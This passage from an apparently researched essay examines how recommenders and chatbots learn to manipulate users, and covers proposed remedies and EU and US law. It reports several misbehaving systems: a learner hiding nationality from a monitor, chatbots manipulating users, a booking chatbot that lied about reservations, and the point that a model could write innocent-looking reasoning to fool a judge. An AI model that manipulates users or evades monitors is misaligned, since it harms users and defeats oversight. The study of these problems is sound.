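where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. In the paper's diagram, the learner has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the current approval, but not on anything later.

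The experimenters compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks, giving both the same feedback. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The ordinary learner came to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let it use nationality in its later decision without alerting a monitor. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply, while the MONA learner's did not change.

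This applies to any tactic that earns its reward only after several steps. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing by showing a partisan user hostile articles now to collect more clicks later, unless the overseer approved of the hostile articles. But Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors state that the method can't prevent harmful behaviour that earns its reward in a single step, such as sycophancy. A chatbot's teaser also earns its reward in a single step if that reward is the user's next message.

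The approval also must not depend on real outcomes. When the experimenters based it on the decisions of a frozen model that completed the task, the learner went back to signalling nationality. A firm could make the same mistake by using predicted retention as its measure of approval. If it kept retraining the predictor on what users did next, it could bring back the long-horizon incentive it meant to remove.

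The method also prevents the learner from discovering good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors don't recommend it for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer in one of the tasks, a small grid world, with a learned one. In the best of its small pilot runs, the learner never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath attributes the gap to weak optimization.

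### When launch tests count the clicks

A firm can remove the incentive from the training objective but bring it back when choosing which version to launch. Suppose it trains one version of the two-item app on a path-specific objective, and that version always shows A. Another version, perhaps because of a different setting, always shows B. A ten-round live test counts real clicks, including those that come from changed tastes, so the second version gets more clicks and the firm launches it.

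Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem on the simulated news site by changing the score the outer loop used. A firm would similarly have to correct its launch-test results for changes in taste. That is harder than correcting a simulation, because the firm would have to estimate what the same people would have clicked on if their tastes had followed the default course.

The published tests of path-specific objectives took place in simulations, and no company appears to have announced a recommender trained on one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that the recommenders of almost all popular platforms are proprietary, so outsiders could easily miss one trained on a path-specific objective.

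## Can influence on users be measured and penalized?

To limit the side effects that a path-specific objective leaves in place, a firm has to estimate how a recommender will change users' tastes, decide which changes are acceptable, and penalize the recommender for the rest. Carroll and colleagues attempt all three steps in their 2022 paper on preference shifts. They want to make the estimate before launch, so that a firm doesn't have to expose users to a harmful recommender to find out what it does.

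### Forecasting the effect of a new recommender

A log records which items people saw and which they chose, but not what they preferred. To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues assume that the chance of a user picking an item rises exponentially with how well it suits the user's current preferences. They train a neural network on the log to estimate a user's preferences from their history, and use the assumed rule to turn that estimate into a predicted choice from the next list. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted choices match the real ones.

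The network can forecast how a user's tastes would change under a recommender that hasn't been launched. It first estimates the user's preferences from the logged history. The new recommender then picks a list, the simulation draws a choice from it, and both are added to the history. This process is repeated many times.

Nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. Engagement was the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The log of simulated users' choices contained 10,000 sequences of ten choices each. They used 7,500 sequences for training and the rest for checking. The recommenders that produced the log chose their lists of items largely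 at random.

The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It also correctly forecast how tastes would drift under a purely random recommender, even though none of the logged data came from one. The estimates remained accurate when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse when it was more wrong. A firm might notice a bad rule, because it would also make predictions of users' actual choices worse.

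### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues penalize departures from *safe shifts*, the courses of preference change they are willing to trust, rather than trying to define a harmful change. In one safe shift, the user's preferences stay as they were initially. In the other, they change as they would under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts.

The distance from a safe shift depends on the items the user actually chose:

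distance = sum over all steps of (engagement under actual preferences − engagement under safe preferences).

Suppose a user's preferences start at 130°, a recommender shifts them to 270°, and the user then clicks on an item at 270°. Engagement is 1 under the user's current preferences but cos 140° ≈ −0.77 under the initial ones, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from the initial preferences. If random recommendations would have shifted the preferences to 80°, engagement under those preferences would be cos 190° ≈ −0.98, and the step would add 1.98 to the distance from the natural course.

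The penalized recommender maximizes the expected value of

engagement − ν₁ × (distance from initial preferences) − ν₂ × (distance from natural shifts),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. Engagement appears inside both distances, so the formula simplifies to a weighted sum of three scores for the same item: engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight. The item at 270° then scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If the recommender had left the user at 130° and shown an item at 105°, that item would be 25° away from all three sets of preferences and would score 3 × 0.91 ≈ 2.7. The recommender therefore does best with items that suit people as they are, as they were, and as they would have become.

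### What the penalty achieved

The simulated users gradually shift their tastes towards what they expect the feed to keep showing them. Their tastes start at around 130°. The experimenters made users' choices more predictable near 80°, and especially near 270°, so engagement is higher there. They did this to give a recommender that looks ahead an incentive to manipulate users towards those tastes, and they acknowledge that real settings may not have this property.

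The experimenters trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender, each with and without the penalty, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulated users:

| Engagement under | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
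| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and did worst on both safe-shift measures. It moved almost all users to one region of the circle, away from where random recommendations would have led them. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05.

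The loss of engagement is about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. By comparison, Kuaishou fully launched its retention system for a 0.2% gain in daily users. A firm could choose smaller penalties, but the paper reports results only for equal weights. The penalized recommender was also trained to maximize the combined score, so the rise in that score shows that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the safe shifts were the right standard.

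In these runs the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, which no firm could do. When the experimenters trained them on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still raised the combined score, from 3.36 to 15.52, and engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the combined scores of those two recommenders at 7.17 and 15.15, which ranked them correctly but gave the unpenalized one more than twice its true score. It also estimated the unpenalized recommender's engagement under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A firm could have used the model to choose the better of the two, but if it approved any recommender that scored above a fixed threshold, it might have approved the harmful one.

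### Which course of change is safe?

Many changes of taste are welcome, so keeping preferences static is a poor goal for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues don't want that either, and they call the initial-preferences baseline very crude. They include it as one of several imperfect standards, hoping that a recommender that does reasonably well on all of them won't do much harm.

"Initial" preferences also means those at the start of the log. If people have used a feed for years, their preferences may already have changed a lot by then. As a partial remedy, the paper uses a second network to infer a user's preferences at the start of the data from later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. These reconstructions were generally less accurate than the forecasts, and they can't recover preferences from before the data begins.

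The natural course can only be approximated, because nobody can observe it. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how people's tastes would change if they could access and take in all content. They use random recommendations instead, because a random feed has no strategy. But its users are still using a feed, and its content comes from a catalogue that creators have filled with whatever did well before. If most of the catalogue is addictive, as in one of Livella and colleagues' simulated populations, the random feed is mostly addictive too, and the resulting habits count as natural under the penalty. Without a feed, people might have spent the evening with friends, and their tastes would have changed for reasons that recommender logs don't record.

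A random feed may also be so dull that real users would leave, which the simulated users couldn't do because they had to choose something from every list. A firm could estimate how people behave without a feed by paying a random group to stay off the app for several months and comparing their choices with those of people who stayed on. That would produce a better baseline for the average user, but not for any particular person.

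Any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes apply to a harmless change. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. Failing to penalize a harmful influence matters more for compulsive use. A cliffhanger in someone's favourite series can keep them watching until two in the morning without changing their tastes, so a penalty on preference shifts would not apply.

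### Asking people, or waiting to see if they return

Another approach is to change what the recommender is rewarded for. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with 18 people from seven major platforms and other institutions, and concluded that signals other than engagement have much unrealized potential. They say many platforms face the same obstacles, namely the quantity and quality of the data and complicated trade-offs between goals.

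Surveys are the most direct of these signals. A platform can ask a small sample of users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Suppose clip A has an expected watch time of 60 seconds and a 30% chance that the viewer would call it worthwhile, while clip B has 40 seconds and 80%. If the score is

watch time + w × (chance of "worthwhile"),

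B ranks higher only when w is above 40. So to rank B higher, the firm has to decide that a worthwhile video is worth more than 40 seconds of extra viewing, and it can't use engagement data to check whether that's right. Setting the penalties ν₁ and ν₂ requires the same kind of decision.

The long YouTube and Facebook tests described earlier suggest that quality signals can eventually make up for any engagement they lose at first. But a recommender trained on predicted survey answers will tend to find the videos that the predictor overrates. If it is rewarded for real answers over many sessions, it can increase its reward by influencing how users answer.

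Retention is easier to collect. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But the user returns whenever a visit has any value, so retention doesn't show how much value it has. In the earlier example, a valued item is worth 2, every item takes time worth 1, and the reflective self wants five items on average. If no item appeals to the impulsive self, the session lasts five items and is worth 5. As the chance of an impulsive continuation, p, rises towards 5/6, the session grows to ten items and its value falls to zero.

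The user keeps coming back up to that point and quits only beyond it. In this example, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the platform can vary only the impulsive appeal of its content. A rule against losing users would therefore stop the platform from doing net harm but still let it reduce the user's benefit to zero. Real people have different alternatives to the app, so some would leave earlier, and falling retention would give some warning. In the live tests at Kuaishou and Chai, training or filtering raised return visits, but neither company established whether people returned out of satisfaction or habit.

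### Separating impulsive from considered use

If a platform could measure p, it could penalize impulsive appeal directly, but removing all of it would be a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, like a well-paced documentary. Suppose a valued item is now worth 2 + 0.8p, with everything else as before:

| Chance of impulsive continuation | Average items per session | Value to the user |
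|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 (approximately) | 13.6 | 0 |

The user is best off at 0.5. Below that, user happiness rises with session length, and above it happiness falls as sessions get longer. A platform that sees only session length can't tell whether it is above or below 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders the feed, would have the same problem.

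They suggest that even a little more data could help. For example, if sessions last nine items on average, and a sample of users say they wanted five, the other four came from impulse. In the model, the average number of impulsive items is p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.8. The platform could repeat this for different kinds of content and cut back on the kinds where p is high and the value is low. The calculation relies on users remembering what they wanted, and on the model's assumption that p stays the same throughout a session.

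In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) describe the difficulty of inferring a user's utility from likes, shares and watch time as a core issue in the debate over whether platforms serve their users. They try to separate useful from impulsive use by its timing, using temporal point processes, which model when events happen. Timing could be informative if a useful session makes people more likely to return for weeks, while the pull of an impulsive one fades within hours. But a habit can also last for weeks, and a model that equated lasting effects with value would count the habit as a benefit.

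*Learning to Suggest Breaks* models users whose hidden level of interest runs down with extended use, so the recommender can suggest a break before interest runs too low. This protects users whose overuse would eventually drive them away. But the objective is still long-term engagement, which would gain little from suggesting breaks to someone who overuses an app for years without tiring of it. The model is also highly simplified, and it is unclear whether it describes real users.

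### Measuring manipulation by chatbots

A chatbot can influence people through its choice of words as well as its choice of subject, so a measure of taste would miss much of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

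Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group then read cards that mostly favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one condition, the chatbot had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment for a donation or a trial of the supplement.

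Tendency is the share of the chatbot's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model checked the replies for these cues, but only in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

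The measures of success compare what participants believed and did after the conversation with what the control group believed and did. Among people who initially disagreed with the side being promoted, the following shares switched to it:

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

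In the policy conversations, the chatbot used manipulative cues more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate, but this made no significant difference to how many people switched positions. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position, while those who saw it malign others or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, so the chatbot may have used guilt on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a chatbot uses manipulative cues and how much it changes people's positions can't stand in for each other as measures.

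Neither measures compulsive use. The chatbot's task was to change opinions, and the study didn't test whether it could keep people talking. The most effective reply in the goodbye experiments, a promise of one more thing, doesn't have to contain any of the eight cues.

### Could the score become a penalty?

A developer could train a chatbot on

user approval − c × (manipulation score),

where c is the strength of the penalty. The score would have to cover a vast number of replies, so in practice it would come from a model that looks for cues. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, which consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than they agreed with lay raters, but both levels of agreement were close to what chance would produce. On subtle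 cases, it isn't clear that there is a stable human standard for the judge to learn.

A penalty with this pattern of errors would favour subtle manipulation. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 blatantly manipulative replies and 1,000 subtle ones, all of which please users, and the judge catches 94% of the blatant replies and half of the subtle ones. Of the 560 that escape the penalty, 500 are subtle. Each round of training makes replies like the ones that escape more common. Williams and colleagues' vetoes failed in a similar way, when their booking chatbot stopped lying about reservations and began talking people out of them.

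Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, may have found traces of the same process in existing models. In their study, 13 models each held 1,000 conversations with a simulated user, and an AI judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Two blatant tactics, denying facts and insisting on a falsehood when challenged, never appeared. Vagueness and undermining the user's perspective were much more common, with average scores between 2 and 3. Yue and colleagues suggest that models use less visible tactics because ordinary safety training penalizes the blatant ones. They didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training, so they can't rule out that the models never had a strong tendency towards flat denial.

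In *CogManip*, unlike in the human study, higher manipulation scores were associated with much greater success. The total score had a correlation of −0.89 with the user's resistance. But GPT-4o played the user in every conversation and a version of the same model was the judge, so the result may partly reflect what GPT-4o classifies as persuasive. A developer who trained against such a score could end up with a chatbot that GPT-4o rates as harmless but that still manipulates people. The judge also read the models' private reasoning. If the penalty took that reasoning into account, a model could lower its score by writing more innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it told the user.

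Penalizing success would avoid some of these problems, because a tactic that changes people's behaviour counts against the chatbot even if no judge recognizes it. But Akbulut and colleagues' measures of success don't distinguish manipulation from persuasion by a good argument, so a chatbot trained against them would learn to be unconvincing. Training would also require results from people for far more conversations than any experiment could supply. If a model predicted those results instead, the chatbot could learn to exploit that model too.

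The human measurements are more useful if developers keep them out of training. A company could train one chatbot with the penalty and one without it, randomly assign users to them, and record how long users stay after saying goodbye and whether they are glad the next day that they stayed. If the penalized chatbot used far fewer cues, but its users stayed just as long and were no more likely to be glad they did, the penalty would have taught it to score well with the judge without reducing its influence on users.

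## Does it matter that nobody intended the tactic?

If safer objectives and penalties fail and a product still learns to keep people using it against their own judgement, the firm that made it may say that nobody intended this. That defence is about the intentions of the firm's staff. Whether the system itself intended the result is a separate question, which researchers have tried to define precisely without assuming that software has a mind.

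### When does a learner intend an outcome?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn, because he would have started the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

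The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons at once. Only the smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice counts as intended, which excludes side effects.

The two-item app shows how this works for a recommender. A viewer clicks on item A half the time, and each showing of item B raises the chance of a click on B from 0.3 towards 0.9. We can treat a ten-round plan as a single action and the course of the viewer's taste as a single outcome:

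| Plan | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the taste for B were guaranteed to rise as it does when B is always shown |
|---|---|---|
| B every time | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| A twice, then B | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| A every time | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A long-horizon learner shows B every time. If the viewer's taste for B were going to rise anyway, the learner would do better to show A twice and then switch to B. So it shows B in the first two rounds because doing so changes the viewer's taste, and by this definition it intends the change.

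A myopic learner that ends up at B by accident can change the viewer's taste just as much. But the change comes too late to affect the click the learner is trained on, so guaranteeing the change wouldn't increase the reward from any other choice. The new taste is therefore a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Everitt and colleagues require the same chain for a control incentive.

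The paper's recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and it earns reward when the user watches. Users watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive, so matching preferences and showing addictive content earn the same reward, and training could settle on either. A recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender still earns reward, but it didn't intend the user to fall asleep because it couldn't influence that.

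The same reasoning can excuse a good deal of harm. If a feed keeps someone watching until two in the morning, it may intend the viewing but not the lost sleep, because the lost sleep adds nothing to its reward. Ward and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to this *direct intent*. Lawyers also recognize *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. By that standard, Bob may have intended to destroy the car.

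The paper also offers a behavioural test, because nobody can easily read a system's beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Other researchers had trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An auditor could apply the same test to a recommender by retraining it on simulated viewers whose taste for B rises by itself. If the recommender no longer showed B early on, that would be evidence that it had been showing B to change viewers' taste.

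The test is reliable only for a system that finds the best strategy after every such change. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the added sentence alerted it to what the instructions were for.

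### Does manipulation require intent?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four dimensions: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system intends to influence them, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper says a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which is a looser definition than Ward and colleagues use.

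The argument for requiring intent is that a definition without it would cover accidents. For example, a recommender that tries options at random might once show somebody a harmful video that happens to raise its reward. The incentive, harm and covertness would all be present, but there would be no systematic pattern. The practical objection to requiring intent is that researchers don't agree on how to measure it or how much of it should count. Several proposed measures also require access to a model of the world that a trained network may not contain in any readable form.

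The paper also cites a philosophical account that falls between these positions. On this view, a person can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they intend some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This fits a firm that trains a system to lengthen sessions without checking how it does so. The paper itself says that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

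Covertness is a poor criterion for manipulation when use is compulsive. The paper argues that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But someone who knows why the feed is hard to close and wishes they could close it fits neither description well, because they haven't accepted the influence and are still free to leave. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

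Using harm as the test for manipulation brings back the problem of choosing a safe shift, since somebody has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but software that orders maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, because it is meant to change what students believe.

### The objective or the effect

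Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act addresses intent in its ban on manipulative AI, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

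The words "or the effect" mean that a firm can't escape the law just by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. But "purposefully" still applies to manipulative techniques, and it is unclear whose purpose counts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, links the word to the planning definition of intent, which doesn't require a system to reason as a human does. On that reading, the long-horizon learner in the two-item app could act purposefully even if its engineers didn't know what it was doing, but the myopic learner would not.

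A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too refers to the objective or the effect, but doesn't include the word "purposefully". It would fit a chatbot that learned to single out such people. It less clearly covers the traits in Williams and colleagues' experiment, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

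Significant harm may be the harder requirement. In the goodbye experiment, a teaser kept people talking for about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. A court would hardly call that significant on its own. A claimant would have to show the combined effect of hundreds of such conversations, and separate the chatbot's contribution from everything else in the person's life.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, relies less on intent. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or "otherwise" materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, whether an engineer, a launch test or a training process created those risks.

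The European Commission has begun to apply these duties to addictive design. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and preliminarily found a breach in February 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also opened formal proceedings against the retailer Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for using the app (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*). In July, the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

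People built the first three of these features, although a learning system may decide when to send a notification. A learned tactic would most likely be found in personalized recommendation, but objecting to that feature doesn't require proof that the recommender has learned one. The findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them.

### A law against addictive design

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. This proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, so it may change.

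The proposal would make intent largely irrelevant. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking its rules on addictive features would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, so the law could apply where nobody buys anything. They also note a clarification that vulnerability could come from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age or disability, which would better match how a personalized system finds susceptible users.

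Under the European proposal, paid random rewards, such as loot boxes in games, would need published odds and an off switch, and firms couldn't offer them to minors. These rules are for variable rewards that somebody built and sells, so they wouldn't obviously cover a feed that had learned to scatter good videos among dull ones. The proposal also covers AI chatbots that encourage users to keep coming back to talk, according to Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času*.

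For adults, the main remedy for addictive features is the right to turn them off. This works best for designed tactics. A user can turn off autoplay because it is a separate feature, but a learned tactic such as delaying the second half of a story exists only in the ranking model's output and can't be turned off separately. The user would have to turn off personalized ranking altogether and lose its benefits.

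Several members of the European Parliament object to the off switch for another reason. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt says the switch leaves responsibility with users even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Her group wants non-personalized recommendations to be the default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also argues that the proposal leaves too much to users, though she welcomes much of it. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate covers subscription traps and misleading prices as well as addictive features, and it comes to about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

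ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive features, saying that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also argues that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, then books and television might be addictive too. A tactic can keep people past the point where they want to stop without making them ill, so the lack of a diagnosis doesn't settle the matter. But the comparison with books is a fair objection to a rule based on heavy use alone, which would penalize good products along with compulsive ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues' two nine-item sessions show.

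The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published *Addictive online design* (2026) on the same day as the proposal. The report reviews the psychology of these features and the evidence on policy measures, including gaps and disagreements in the research. It describes problematic use as a possible result of addictive design. To test the disputed remedies, researchers could compare giving people an off switch with turning the feature off by default, then ask them whether they were happier with their use. The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds shows that changing everyone's default can substantially reduce use, but it doesn't show that an optional switch would.

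### American courts and state laws

In the leading US case so far, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in 2026 for designing addictive platforms. TikTok had settled before trial. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports damages of $6 million and says this was the first time a US jury had found major social media companies liable on this ground. The sum is tiny for companies of this size, but the decision could lead them to change their designs to avoid further lawsuits.

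Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. It doesn't require intent to harm, and a firm can be negligent about a danger it didn't know about but should have. The negligence finding is therefore the part of the verdict that matters most for learned tactics. The verdict doesn't establish that training produced a tactic nobody designed, since a company can also be negligent in adding a feature its engineers fully understand.

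According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, most American consumer laws on deceptive practices don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. A firm whose staff wrote enthusiastic emails about hooking users is therefore in a worse legal position than one whose software learned the same tactic where there is no such evidence of intent.

Some state laws make intent irrelevant by regulating a type of product. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors, and they define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user to choose content. Nobody has to prove that a particular feed is addictive or that anyone wanted it to be. But the definition also covers harmless personalized feeds, and it could exclude a feed that showed everyone the same cliffhangers.

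New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. These duties apply whether a chatbot's clinginess comes from its training, its prompt or the person who wrote its character. But the reminders may do little to counter a teaser that works within 80 seconds of a goodbye.

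### Is an unforeseen result a choice?

A firm can argue that it didn't design a tactic that its system found through optimization. Its engineers chose a reasonable objective, such as return visits, and the system found a pattern that none of them had imagined. That pattern may be spread across millions of numbers in a model, with no line of code to review. On this view, the firm is no more to blame than a publisher is when a reader can't put a novel down.

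This defence is partly convincing when the result was hard to foresee. It also matters for proposals that tie liability to intention. ABC Color's *Expertos piden abordar el uso problemático de internet* (2026) describes a *Lancet Psychiatry* commission that wants companies to be legally responsible for harm from the "intentional design" of their platforms and algorithms. A strict reading of that standard would cover an autoplay button but might not cover a learned tactic with the same effect.

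Even if the firm didn't choose the tactic, it chose the metric and the time horizon, decided what its launch tests would measure, and kept the version that won. A firm that repeatedly selects for longer sessions should expect sessions to get longer, though it may not predict how. Novels differ because publishers don't revise them overnight based on how long people kept reading.

A firm's responsibility also changes with what it learns later. For example, once Facebook's staff had worked out why the 2018 ranking rewarded outrage, the company chose to keep that part of the formula for other content. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o is an intermediate case, because the company had been warned by some testers' doubts but didn't yet have an explanation.

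Negligence offers a way to say how much a firm should have done before it knew. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats it as negligent to skip a precaution when

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a new recommender could introduce a tactic that wastes $40 million worth of users' time, and a $1 million trial would reliably catch it. If the chance of such a tactic is 1%, the expected harm is $400,000 and the firm may reasonably skip the trial, but at 5% the expected harm is $2 million and skipping it is negligent. Evidence that engagement training can produce these tactics therefore affects what a careful firm should do, even if it comes from another company's product or from a simulation. However, simulations only weakly support any particular percentage, and lost time is hard to value in dollars.

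A rule that required actual knowledge would discourage firms from looking for harm. A firm that surveyed its users about regret might discover a problem and become liable, while a competitor that recorded only watch time would avoid liability because it didn't know. Negligence reduces the advantage of not knowing because it also covers what a firm should have found out. A rule based purely on effect would remove that advantage, but would also make firms pay for harms that no reasonable test could have revealed.

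Each of these rules depends on someone being able to reconstruct what the system did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites a legal scholar's warning that firms that personalize heavily may produce too many different experiences to monitor or recover later. Without records of what the system showed a user, neither the user nor the firm can prove whether it held anything back.
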